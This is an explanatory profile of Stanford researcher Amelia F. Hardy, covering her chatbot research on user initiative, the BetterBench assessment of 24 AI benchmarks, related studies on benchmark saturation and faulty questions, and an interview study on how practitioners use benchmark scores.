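# Amelia F. Hardy: career and research on AI evaluation

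## Who is Amelia Hardy and what is her role at Stanford?

Amelia F. Hardy is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how people test AI systems and how much to rely on the results. She is Industry Partnerships Director at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a research centre in the School of Engineering. The centre's *Our People* page listed her line of research as "Constrained decision problems" in November 2026. She shared first authorship of *BetterBench* (2024), which assessed 24 AI benchmarks, with Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student. The two also shared first authorship of an interview study on how practitioners use benchmark scores. Hardy and Houjun Liu shared first authorship of the work on ASTPrompter, a method for finding likely inputs that draw unsafe output from a language model.

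*What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a dataset or group of datasets, together with a metric, that a community of researchers has taken up as a shared way to compare methods. A typical benchmark is a set of school mathematics problems scored by the percentage of right answers. Many of the models that researchers compare this way are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots.

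Hardy has worked on both benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmark scores are easy to compare because every model gets the same questions, but the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) warns that they can mislead if the scores come from gaming the test or if the test has little to do with real needs. In red-teaming, a tester searches for inputs that make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failures, and does not need a list of questions beforehand.

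### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

Three professors direct the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the non-profit Center for AI Safety: Clark Barrett, who works on formal verification; Grace Gao, who works on navigation; and Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on decision-making under uncertainty and has supervised much of Hardy's research. The centre's *Executive Overview* (2026), written for companies thinking of joining, lists more than 16 affiliated faculty and more than 30 graduate students. Their research topics include self-driving cars, aircraft, surgical robots, mathematical proofs about neural networks, the failure modes of foundation models, human oversight of AI, and regulation.

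The Stanford Center for AI Safety offers companies three tiers of annual membership, according to its *Industry Affiliates Program* page. For $50,000, a member gets invitations to the annual summit and speaker series, display of its logo and a discount on some executive courses. The $150,000 tier adds access to students for recruiting, a yearly meeting with faculty and engagement with one research theme. The $300,000 tier adds a second theme, work with several research groups and support for a named scholar or project. Members of the upper two tiers can send a visiting scholar to Stanford for another $75,000.

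Under the Stanford Center for AI Safety's rules, its researchers share everything that comes out of member funding with all members and the public, and release their software as open source. Members can ask for additional money to go to a particular area or professor, but the program director decides the allocation. The centre also offers top-tier members a part in defining flagship projects. In early 2026, the members were the self-driving-truck company Torc Robotics, Accenture and NRI. Other sponsors included Ford, Siemens, IBM, two philanthropic funders and two US federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. None of the companies with the leading chatbots was listed.

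The exact date Hardy took over industry partnerships is unclear. The membership document, last updated on 5 February 2026, still listed Kiana Jafari, the centre's executive director, as responsible for them, but by April the centre's *Our People* page listed Hardy in the role. This suggests she was appointed in early 2026. However, the February document also advertised a September 2025 meeting as the next one, so parts of it were out of date and she may have started earlier. In August, the industry page still listed Jafari as the contact for companies.

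The research line beside Hardy's name refers to constrained decision problems. In an ordinary decision problem, an agent chooses a series of actions to maximize its expected reward. A constrained problem also limits a second quantity, such as the energy a rover uses while navigating. If the energy were simply subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward would justify using any amount of it. A constraint prevents this on average, but single runs can still exceed the limit because it usually applies to the expected amount.

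Hardy's papers are mostly about chatbots, evaluation, red-teaming and aviation, not constrained decision problems. The bibliographic database csauthors.net lists ten entries from 2020 to 2025 on its *Amelia F. Hardy* page, including one duplicate, and none of the titles mentions such problems. The closest she has come to the subject is some work on planning algorithms at Kochenderfer's laboratory.

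### From neural network verification to chatbots

Hardy describes the rest of her career in a CV whose latest entries date from around the end of 2024. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Stanford in 2019. As an undergraduate, she worked in Chris Ré's lab on Memex, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. She wrote software that matched tattoos across photographs in dark-web advertisements so that investigators could search for individuals.

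In 2018 she joined the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), which Kochenderfer directs. According to Stanford HAI's *Mykel Kochenderfer* profile, he came to Stanford from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where his work on collision avoidance led to ACAS X, an international standard for systems that keep aircraft apart. Hardy's task at SISL was to survey and implement algorithms that formally verify neural networks, including networks for airborne collision avoidance. A formal verifier tries to prove that no input in a whole range, such as every speed and heading within certain bounds, can produce a forbidden output. This guarantee is much stronger than testing some of the inputs can give, but it requires a precise definition of what is forbidden. Writing that definition is feasible for a collision-avoidance network but mostly not for conversation, the subject Hardy turned to next.

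From 2019 to 2020, Hardy was a machine learning engineer at Woebot Labs, the maker of a mental-health chatbot. She built models that detected crises, moods and activities in what users wrote, and she managed the team that labelled the training data. The linguist and computer scientist Dan Jurafsky advised the work.

### Chirpy Cardinal

She then joined Stanford's team for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which universities build social chatbots for the public to try. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor of language processing, was the faculty adviser, and the team's bot was called Chirpy Cardinal. Users in the United States who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device reached one of the competing bots at random, without learning which, and could leave at any time. The Stanford AI Lab points out that this gave researchers a rare opportunity to work with people who talked to a bot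 for their own reasons rather than because they were paid.

Hardy worked on the first version of the Chirpy bot, advised the team behind the second, and co-wrote the papers on both. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's *Amelia Hardy* page, the first version came second in its competition, and the second version came second of nine in the next, with an average user rating of 3.58 out of 5.

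The design mixed scripted lines with text from a neural network. Scripted lines are predictable but sound stiff. Generated text is more flexible but, as Hardy explained in Stanford HAI's *How to Create Better Chatbot Conversations* (2021), hard to keep consistent. "There's no intuition of what it means to empathize, or what baseball is," she said of such machines. As a rule of thumb, the team had the bot open each topic with a scripted question, since the network was better at continuing a conversation than starting one. They also let the network run for only a few turns at a time to keep it from drifting. The average conversation lasted about two minutes, but a tenth of users stayed for more than ten minutes.

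Some users also complained to Chirpy that it asked too many questions. It asked one on nearly every turn to keep the conversation moving. The team had already seen a similar problem in one part of the first bot. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See, Kenealy and colleagues, 2020) reports that users tired of being repeatedly asked to name a favourite something, and many could not think of anything. The team tried replacing questions with plain remarks, and also tried remarks followed by questions. It saw a merit in the combination because the remark gives the user an example and a brief break from being the focus before the question comes.

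Hardy made the complaint into a study of its own. Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, asked how a bot can get people to steer. They first had to say what steering is. Their scale has five levels, according to how far the user changes the conversation's path:

- None: a yes to a yes/no question, or "I'm not sure".
- Low: a direct answer within the bot's topic, such as "dogs" when the bot asks for a favourite animal.
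- Medium: the same word in reply to an open invitation to choose a topic, or an answer that volunteers more than the bot asked for.
- High: a question back to the bot, or a command.
- Abrupt: a change of direction that shows displeasure, such as telling the bot that this is boring.

Context matters here as much as wording, which is why "dogs" appears at two levels.

They then tested three techniques from research on human conversation. A bot can make statements instead of asking questions, or it can disclose something about itself, which tends to make the other person do the same. It can also back-channel, saying "mm-hmm" or "I see" to let the user keep talking. In two experiments, the bot randomly varied a single turn. One compared a question, a statement and the two together, and the other compared a personal opinion, a personal experience and a general remark. Two more experiments covered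 longer stretches of conversation, in which the bot dropped its questions, or back-channelled, at none, a third, two thirds or all of the opportunities.

Statements alone worked better than questions or a combination of the two. Replacing questions with statements made users' replies 23% longer on average. Stating an opinion worked better than stating an experience or a general fact. Back-channelling was the most effective technique, but only in moderation. Using it a third of the time worked better than using it never, two thirds of the time, or always.

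Amazon allowed the teams only one optional rating at the end of each conversation, which was noisy and too coarse to measure initiative. The study instead used a computer to measure the length of replies and the number and variety of noun phrases in them. These measures are indirect, since a person can talk at length and still follow the bot's lead. Hardy and colleagues therefore had a small set of replies labelled by hand with the five levels of initiative, found that the automatic measures correlated with the labels, and annotated a further set to confirm the gains. This is decent support, but it comes from small samples and from one bot, and only from the parts of that bot flexible enough to handle unexpected answers. The Stanford AI Lab did not expect the results to carry over perfectly to other bots.

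The result is also slightly at odds with what happened with the earlier bot, where following a remark with a question had looked promising. But the earlier experiment looked at whether users named something new to talk about, which is exactly what a question asks for, while the later one looked at how much users took charge.

### Evaluation, and the return to SISL

In 2022 Hardy moved to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, under Percy Liang, where she led a team of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers working on benchmarks for dialogue with language models. She also co-authored a large study of how people and language models work together. She returned to SISL in 2023. Hardy lists several projects there: BetterBench, the red-teaming work, a project with Airbus on language models for aviation safety, which she led, and two projects on planning with incomplete information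 about the state of the world. In one of the planning projects, she used a generative model to produce example trajectories for a planner to search through. The other was an open-source implementation of a standard search algorithm. She also contributed to the chapter on responsible AI in the 2024 AI Index, Stanford's yearly report on AI.

Hardy finished a master's degree in computer science in December 2024, the highest degree on her CV. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists her among its staff, not its graduate students.

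The same few people recur in this later work. Kochenderfer is an author of BetterBench, the interview study and ASTPrompter. ASTPrompter is based on adaptive stress testing, a method from his field that searches for the most likely ways a system can fail. Schmidt Sciences' *Mykel Kochenderfer* page describes his project to build an automated evaluation of language models using the same method, as part of the funder's programme on trustworthy AI.

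Reuel, a member of SISL and the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab, worked with Hardy on both benchmark papers and on the policy brief that followed BetterBench. Liu worked with Hardy on red-teaming and is listed by the centre as a master's candidate working on safeguards for language models. Jafari, who studies teams of people and AI agents, co-wrote the interview study with Hardy before the two became colleagues on the centre's staff.

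### Teaching and workshops

Hardy was head course assistant for Kochenderfer's Decision Making Under Uncertainty. Her website links to a lecture on policy gradients that she gave for the course. Policy gradient methods improve a decision rule by small steps in the direction that raises its expected reward. She also assisted in courses on logic, language processing and general game playing, and in Introduction to AI Safety. She was a facilitator for Stanford's XCS courses in four subjects, including natural language understanding and machine learning with graphs. She has reviewed papers for the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems* and for AAAI, one of the main AI conferences.

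In April 2025, Hardy was one of fifteen organisers of a workshop on "human-AI coevolution" at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Singapore, along with Jafari, Liu and Kochenderfer (ICLR, 2025). The workshop covered the feedback loop that arises when people and AI systems adapt to each other. The organisers asked for approaches that go beyond performance benchmarks, including studies of how long-term use of an AI system affects people's own decisions. A benchmark of fixed questions cannot measure such effects because it scores only the model, at a single moment. Hardy was the contact for the track of very short papers and gave the closing remarks with Dylan Asmar, another co-author of the interview study. Jafari, Liu and Asmar are among the organisers of a successor workshop on measuring teams of people and AI agents, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2026, but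 Hardy is not listed (NeurIPS, *Human-AI Coevolution*, 2026).

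## What did BetterBench find about the quality of AI benchmarks?

BetterBench assesses how well people design, build, document and maintain AI benchmarks. Its six authors, led by Reuel and Hardy, scored 24 benchmarks in 2024 and found large differences in quality between tests whose results AI companies report side by side. On average, the benchmarks were reasonably well designed but poorly implemented, and few came with scripts for reproducing their published results.

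The idea came from Reuel's frustration. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025), a talk on evaluation, she recalled that she had wanted to build a benchmark and found only one blog post on how to do it well.

### Building the assessment

Reuel and colleagues began by reading what other fields had written about benchmarking, from transistor hardware to bioinformatics. Bioinformaticians, for example, recommend updating a benchmark over time so that developers cannot tune their methods to it. The team also held unstructured interviews with more than 20 people: benchmark developers, model developers, model users, AI researchers and policymakers. From these conversations it drew up a lifecycle with five stages:

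- Design: the developers choose what to test, and with which tasks and metrics.
- Implementation: they gather the data and write the code that scores a model.
- Documentation: they explain how the benchmark works and where its limits lie.
- Maintenance: they keep the code working and respond to users.
- Retirement: they withdraw the benchmark, for instance because models have reached its ceiling.

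The team then turned the tasks at each stage into criteria. It scored only those that a benchmark's developer controls and that the authors and interviewees agreed on. The team left out some choices because the right answer depends on the benchmark's purpose. For example, changing the questions regularly makes them harder to memorise but makes old and new scores harder to compare. Retirement has no criteria either, since nobody can judge the retirement of a benchmark still in use. That left 46 criteria: 14 for design, 10 for implementation, 19 for documentation and 3 for maintenance.

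### How the scoring works

A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its developers acknowledge the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. One of the design criteria is about human performance, which helps a reader judge whether a model's score is impressive. The reviewers scored it like this:

- 0 points: the developers give no human score and do not explain why.
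- 5 points: they mention human performance in passing but give no measurement.
- 10 points: they give a human score but not how they obtained it.
- 15 points: they give the score and explain how they obtained it.
- Not applicable: people cannot do the task, so the criterion drops out of the average.

Three authors first scored the same benchmark separately to find criteria they interpreted differently, then clarified the guidelines. At least two authors then reviewed each benchmark by hand, using only what its developers had published, and had to agree on the final score. A third author could settle disagreements but was never needed.

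The score for a stage is the average over its applicable criteria. The design score stands alone, and the other three stages combine into a usability score, weighted by their number of applicable criteria. If all of them apply, the formula is:

Usability = (10 × implementation + 19 × documentation + 3 × maintenance) ÷ 32

Documentation makes up about 59% of the usability score and implementation only 31%. A benchmark with 3 points for implementation, 14 for documentation and 10 for maintenance would score 10.2, just above the 10 points that the team treats as reasonably good, even though its code would be close to unusable.

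### What the team found

Sixteen of the benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, were for foundation models. The other eight were for systems such as game-playing agents and medical image classifiers.

| Average score | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
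| The 16 for foundation models | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| The other 8 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

Implementation was the weakest stage in both groups. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script for replicating the results in their original paper, and another four had scripts for only some of the results. Only three showed a build status, an automatic sign that the latest version of the code runs. Without working scripts, outsiders may have to rewrite the scoring code, which can introduce small differences that change a model's score.

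Better-designed benchmarks also tended to be more usable. The correlation was 0.69 across all 24 and 0.73 for the foundation-model benchmarks. It was 0.48 for the other eight, which is not statistically significant in so small a group.

The best-known result compares MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with GPQA, which has 448, written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. MMLU got the lowest weighted average of all the benchmarks, 5.5, against 11.0 for GPQA. Yet Anthropic reported both when it introduced Claude 3, without mentioning the difference in quality, and the UK AI Safety Institute included both in Inspect, its evaluation software. Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers expect reviewers to want many metrics and leave readers to pick out the relevant ones, but do not accuse AI companies of wanting to mislead.

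MMLU scored 5.5 because it did badly on things like code, documentation and upkeep. The score doesn't measure how many of MMLU's questions are wrong.

### Signal and noise

For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither ran the same model several times nor reported the statistical significance or uncertainty of their results. A language model's word choice is usually partly random, so its score on the same questions can change from run to run.

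Suppose model A scores 82% on a benchmark and model B scores 80%. If three runs give A 81.8, 82.0 and 82.2, and give B 79.8, 80.0 and 80.2, then A wins all nine pairings of runs. If the runs are instead 78, 82 and 86 for A, and 76, 80 and 84 for B, the averages are the same, but B wins three of the nine pairings. Someone who sees only one run of each model cannot tell which case they are in.

Reuel and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the evaluation with different random seeds or sampling settings and report the mean and variance. In her 2025 talk, Reuel said that almost all benchmarks fail to separate signal from noise, a stronger claim than the paper's count of 14 out of 24 supports.

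### Weaknesses of the method

All criteria within a score count equally, so naming a licence earns as much as publishing the evaluation code. The scoring is also coarse, since a benchmark that barely meets a criterion and one that almost fully meets it both get 10 points. Some criteria rely on rough proxies. A benchmark with no open complaints on its code page gets full marks for its feedback channel, even if nobody uses it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this and say they preferred an imperfect measure of maintenance to none.

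BetterBench also acknowledges that developers could game the assessment by meeting only the easy criteria, but argues that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that meets none. This is a fair defence of the checklist, which is meant to help developers improve, but a weaker defence of the scores. Easy improvements can change which of two benchmarks scores higher, and a person choosing between them needs that order to be right.

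The biggest omission is construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. BetterBench gives points to developers who define the ability and explain how the tasks relate to it, but it does not assess whether the explanation is correct. Reuel and colleagues say that checking this would take in-depth analysis by experts in each subject, and that they offer only a minimum standard.

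GPQA was one of the better benchmarks in the assessment, but Reuel is not convinced that it is good evidence of "graduate-level reasoning", the label under which Anthropic reported a score of 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. She objects that GPQA has only multiple-choice questions, covers only three sciences and does not necessarily test reasoning. To support such a broad claim, she would want evidence that the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with a known standard or real-world outcomes, breaks reasoning down into the right measurable parts, and generalises to other settings.

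A benchmark's developers can only partly prevent contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. They can encrypt the test files or add a unique string of characters that lets AI companies find the files and remove them from training data, though they can't force companies to do so. BetterBench gives credit for both measures, but few of the 24 benchmarks used either.

BetterBench also assesses itself with the checklist. Many items did not apply, since it evaluates benchmarks and not models. The paper also marks the item on replication scripts as not applicable, with a note that the code would follow on publication, although its scale does not give full marks for a promise of code.

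### The policy brief, the press and the website

In December 2024, Reuel and colleagues used the findings to advise policymakers in a Stanford HAI brief. They want official guidance to state that benchmarks differ in quality, and they want developers to explain how good the benchmarks they use are. They also call for research on saturation, contamination and construct validity. Many improvements would take little effort, such as naming a contact person or documenting the code. Benchmark quality matters directly to governments because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks as a way to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings extra obligations for its developer.

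The brief does not fully match the paper. It gives MMLU and GPQA usability scores of 5.0 and 10.9, and it lists 11 implementation criteria, which would bring the total to 47. It also describes the correlation between design and usability as significant for both groups of benchmarks, but the paper's figures do not support this for the group of eight.

The press mostly quoted Reuel. "It's kind of like the Wild West when it comes to benchmarks," she said in Tech Brew's *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence* (2025). She said weak benchmarks survive partly because getting a new one to work can take months and a lot of computing power, so developers stay with the ones they already have running.

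The team promised a "living" repository that would grow as new benchmarks appeared. On the BetterBench website, users can sort and filter the assessments and open a detailed breakdown for each benchmark. Developers can submit a benchmark or request a re-assessment. In September 2026, the front page still mentioned 24 benchmarks and carried an invitation to the 2024 NeurIPS conference. The database may be larger than the front page indicates, but the project does not appear to be updated often.

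The checklist may have had more influence. Reuel said in her talk that benchmark creators had adopted it widely, though she gave no figures. The version printed in the paper has 40 items instead of 46 because it omits six documentation criteria, including those on metadata and data annotation.

The scores describe the benchmarks as they were in 2024. Some go out of date by design, because a benchmark earns full marks for code maintenance only if someone updated or checked its code within the past year.

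### Saturation since 2024

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues wrote that most of the benchmarks they had looked at were not saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they examined. They name HumanEval, one of the 24 benchmarks assessed in BetterBench, as an example of rapid saturation. Kochenderfer advised on the study, but Hardy was not an author.

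Their definition requires that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the highest that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model might lead to clear differences in scores again.

To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, which is the variation expected from using a limited number of questions. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and they call 0.7 or above high. It does not depend on how high the scores are, so it can also flag a benchmark on which all the leading models have similarly low scores.

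The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The standard error of a score s on n questions is normally √(s(1−s)/n), but Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 88% and the fifth-best 86%, the square root gives a standard error of about 10.6 points for the gap and an index of 0.97, which is very high. Using the full 400 gives about 2.4 points and an index of 0.49, which is moderate. When the team repeated its analysis with the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking from least to most saturated barely changed, however, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

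Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula assigns them less noise.

Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, which is surprising if contamination is a main cause. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. There was also no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks, and this evidence is stronger because there were 28 of one and 31 of the other. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to hold up better than others of similar age.

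Saturation, when all the leading models score nearly perfectly on a test, is not always bad. If the test is valid, the models have mastered the task. But without construct validity, nobody can tell whether the models have mastered the task or the test has stopped measuring anything useful.

### Faulty questions

BetterBench's 46 criteria don't include checking whether a benchmark's answers are right. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a Stanford study that Reuel co-authored, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find questions worth checking. They assume that a benchmark measures a single ability, as people implicitly do when they sum up a model in one average score. Models that do well on one question should then tend to do well on the others. If strong models often fail a question that weak models pass, the question may be flawed.

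The team applied this to nine benchmarks and had reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker, check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of those questions had real flaws. Some medical questions in MMLU referred to a missing photograph or chart. In a Thai exam, scanning software had turned a seven into a three, which removed the right answer from the options. For one GSM8K question that asked for a price, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

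Grading faults like this can be far more common than wrong answers. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid as scored on the HELM leaderboard, and more than 90% of those had a grading problem. This supports BetterBench's emphasis on implementation, since a sound question is of little use if the code marks correct answers wrong.

A few bad questions can also reorder a ranking. An earlier audit found that about 5% of GSM8K's questions were invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before GSM8K was revised and second from the top afterward. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) misreports the 5% figure as the share of benchmarks that are flawed.

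The method can wrongly flag a good question that needs a different skill from the rest. It can also miss faults because AI models resemble each other much more than human test-takers do. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and updating the set every quarter. This requires continuing work from people who often move on once a benchmark is released. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the study's senior authors, told Stanford HAI that the reaction had been "mixed", with most people accepting the need for more reliable measurement but reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

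## Do benchmark scores help people choose between AI models?

Even a benchmark with no faulty questions usually tests a model by itself. People who use a model rephrase their questions, ignore some of its answers and correct others, so the model with the best score may not be the best one to work with. Hardy helped to test this two years before BetterBench, as third author of *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers did five kinds of task with a language model: holding a conversation, answering quiz questions, solving crosswords, editing summaries and writing metaphors. Hardy led the team that studied the conversations.

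### Testing models with people

The study compared four models of the time. Davinci was OpenAI's large GPT-3 model, and Jumbo was a competing model from AI21 Labs. TextDavinci was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and TextBabbage was a much smaller model with the same kind of training. The software recorded what users did and what the model returned, producing 1,015 records.

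Researchers can measure the final result or the process of reaching it, from the user's view or an outsider's, and they can ask about quality or preference. Ordinary benchmarks cover only one of these eight combinations, the quality of the final result as an outsider or a computer measures it.

The disagreement was clearest for the summaries. Users edited each model's summaries until they were satisfied, and other workers judged a sample of the unedited ones.

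| Model | Words changed per summary | Helpfulness, according to users (out of 5) | Summaries consistent with the document, according to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 12.4 | 4.2 | 65% |
| Davinci | 14.2 | 3.8 | 57% |
| Jumbo | 15.1 | 3.3 | 56% |
| TextBabbage | 16.3 | 3.4 | 89% |

The outsiders rated TextBabbage best, yet its summaries needed the most editing, probably because it copied from the documents. On average, a word in one of its summaries belonged to a run of about 16 words copied from the document, compared with about 4 for TextDavinci. Copied text is unlikely to contradict its source, but it can still need a lot of editing.

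The quiz used questions from MMLU. On nutrition, TextBabbage had the lowest accuracy by itself, but people who used it tied for the best result. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo did worst, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Such reversals were in the minority, and each subject had only six questions. Overall, people did best with TextDavinci, answering 69% of questions correctly, compared with 48% to 54% with the other models. So the model that scores highest on a benchmark isn't always the one people do best with, but this study is weak evidence about how often that happens.

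Users can also misjudge how helpful a model is. Crossword players rated TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one, and its users did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent, confident errors for help.

In Hardy's part of the study, 189 workers chatted with the models and marked individual replies. TextDavinci scored highest on most measures, but Davinci's replies were more often specific to what the user had said (92% versus 83%), and users were as willing to keep talking to Davinci as to TextDavinci. When a user mentioned having a cat, all five of TextDavinci's sampled replies included a question about the cat's name. Davinci's five replies were more varied, but one of them, "This sentence is false," was unrelated to the cat.

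These models are now old, and Lee and colleagues guessed that training for chat had since narrowed the gap between test scores and usefulness. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) repeated the quiz with newer models and 396 questions instead of 30. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o beat the small model Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, GPT-4o's lead shrank to 9 points if they could use the chatbot immediately, and to 5 if they first tried the question themselves. People often left out part of the question, which made it harder for the chatbot to answer correctly, but they also caught some of its mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

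The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated how much a user would gain from the better one, which matters to anyone deciding whether that model is worth a higher price. Part of the mismatch came from the test format. When the models could answer only with a letter, as on many leaderboards, their scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. Letting them answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points.

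### The interview study

In *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues asked people who work with AI models whether benchmark scores help them make decisions. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States over Zoom, eight of them in research, eight in product and three in policy. The group included professors, doctoral students, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. The team also sought out people who had decided against using benchmarks.

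The interviews were semi-structured: the interviewer worked from a list of questions but could follow up on anything interesting. The team analysed them using grounded theory, a method for building an explanation out of the data. From about 142,000 words of transcript, the researchers extracted 521 passages, mostly single sentences, and labelled them by theme. They then looked for connections between the themes, which produced 85 codes in 13 categories. Several people coded the passages and settled their disagreements in discussion.

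### Relative and absolute signals

All the interviewees used scores to see whether a model does better than another model or its own previous version. Few used them to judge whether a model is good enough for a job. An engineer who builds benchmarks for industry gave the example of a legal test on which the models all score between 70% and 80%. A buyer can't tell whether to rely on them or wait for 95%. But if people score 60% on the same test, the models are doing very well.

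According to Hardy and colleagues, a poor benchmark score stops a model more readily than a good score gets it deployed. Good scores mostly led to more testing. When scores dropped, developers looked for a mistake, and one research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

This seems plausible, but it rests on a few people's accounts, and one software developer had never seen anyone launch a model, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. The coded passages also suggest that scores influence some decisions. Ten described a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 described a decision that a result had influenced, and only two described a result that made no difference. These are counts of remarks, though, so one person can account for several.

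Researchers accepted a higher score as success in itself. One doctoral student said the goal in academia is "to just push the number higher", and the leader of an AI team said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Product and policy staff have to think about what happens after release, so they wanted evidence about their own users and tasks. A research scientist at a company said he gets "very nervous" when colleagues call a model ready to launch because of a benchmark. Nobody can know in advance how people will use a model, so he wanted developers to bring in test users, as they would for other products.

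Benchmarks worked best when the test closely resembled the task the model would be used for. Developers of speech recognition were happy with their benchmarks because the standard metric, word error rate, is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, which is what its users care about. But in medicine, a researcher had found that scores on multiple-choice tests were poor predictors of how models perform in a clinic.

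A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. If that is right, scores are a weaker measure of even relative performance than the study's summary implies. They would be more useful to a developer tracking its own model than to a customer choosing between models from different companies.

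### The technology-acceptance model

Why do people keep reporting scores that they don't trust for big decisions? Hardy and colleagues looked for an answer in research on how people take up new technology. Fred Davis's Technology Acceptance Model, from 1989, has two factors: whether people think a tool is useful and whether they think it is easy to use. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined it with other theories into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which has four conditions:

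- Performance expectancy: people expect the tool to help them do their job.
- Effort expectancy: they expect it to be easy to use.
- Social influence: they believe that people who matter to them think they should use it.
- Facilitating conditions: they believe that their organisation and its technical systems support its use.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks meet every condition except performance expectancy. Interviewees generally found them easy to use, most come with supporting software, and the pressure to use them is strong. One doctoral student said people test language models on MMLU and similar benchmarks because everyone else does. Benchmarks do meet the performance expectancy condition in research, where a better score is often the goal, but product and policy staff didn't think the scores gave them enough information. The venture capitalist said public benchmarking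 "has become like propaganda". The theory treats performance expectancy as the most important of the four conditions, which would explain why the product and policy staff look at benchmarks and then run other tests.

Quotations support the study's points about social pressure and usefulness, but there is little direct evidence that benchmarks are easy to use. BetterBench also casts doubt on that claim, since most of the benchmarks it covered lacked easy-to-run replication scripts. Popular benchmarks may be easy to run because other people have repackaged them, or many interviewees may have read published scores and rarely run the tests. Effort may be a bigger obstacle to using benchmarks than the study suggests.

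### Recommendations and human evaluation

Hardy and colleagues want benchmark developers to start from a particular use. They compare this to hiring, where experience with the job's tasks matters more than broad traits such as intelligence. They also want developers to involve users and experts in choosing the tasks and metrics. One policy researcher asked experts to design a benchmark's grading rubrics and set up a system that let them change a rubric and see how the grades changed.

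Their other recommendations, many of which came from the interviewees, include:

- Explain how people should and should not interpret a score, and give a human score for comparison.
- Include tasks of widely varying difficulty, so that the benchmark takes longer to saturate.
- Report several numbers when improving one tends to make another worse.
- Collect private test data to avoid contamination.
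- Give benchmark development more time, money and recognition. A doctoral student complained that conferences demand benchmark results but tend to reject papers that introduce a benchmark.

A company's internal benchmark may suit its own needs very well, but if the data is private, outsiders can't check the benchmark or compare other models on it. It therefore can't serve as a shared standard, which is what the interviewees valued most in public benchmarks.

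Interviewees in all three groups also thought that benchmarks should supplement human evaluation, not replace it. Human testers can try things that aren't on any list of questions and adapt when a new kind of model makes the old tests obsolete. But thorough human testing is expensive, so most of the testing came from developers trying out their own models. The crossword users felt helped by a model that sometimes made their answers worse, so a good human evaluation has to measure what people achieve with a model as well as how much they like it.

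### Weaknesses of the interviews

Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were men and two were women. The team recruited interviewees through professional contacts, recommendations from other interviewees, and posts on LinkedIn and X. This probably favoured people with strong views about benchmarks. Three people are too few to represent policy work, and only a small share of the sample had rejected benchmarks altogether. Two quotations carry labels that don't match the list of interviewees, so readers can't tell whose views they are.

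The most serious weakness is probably the reliance on self-report. Experts often complain about benchmarks, so interviewees who want to look competent have a reason to say they don't rely on them. Real decisions may depend on scores more than interviewees say. Hardy and colleagues recommend adding surveys or observation. Observing companies as they choose a model would be the better check, because surveys also rely on self-report.

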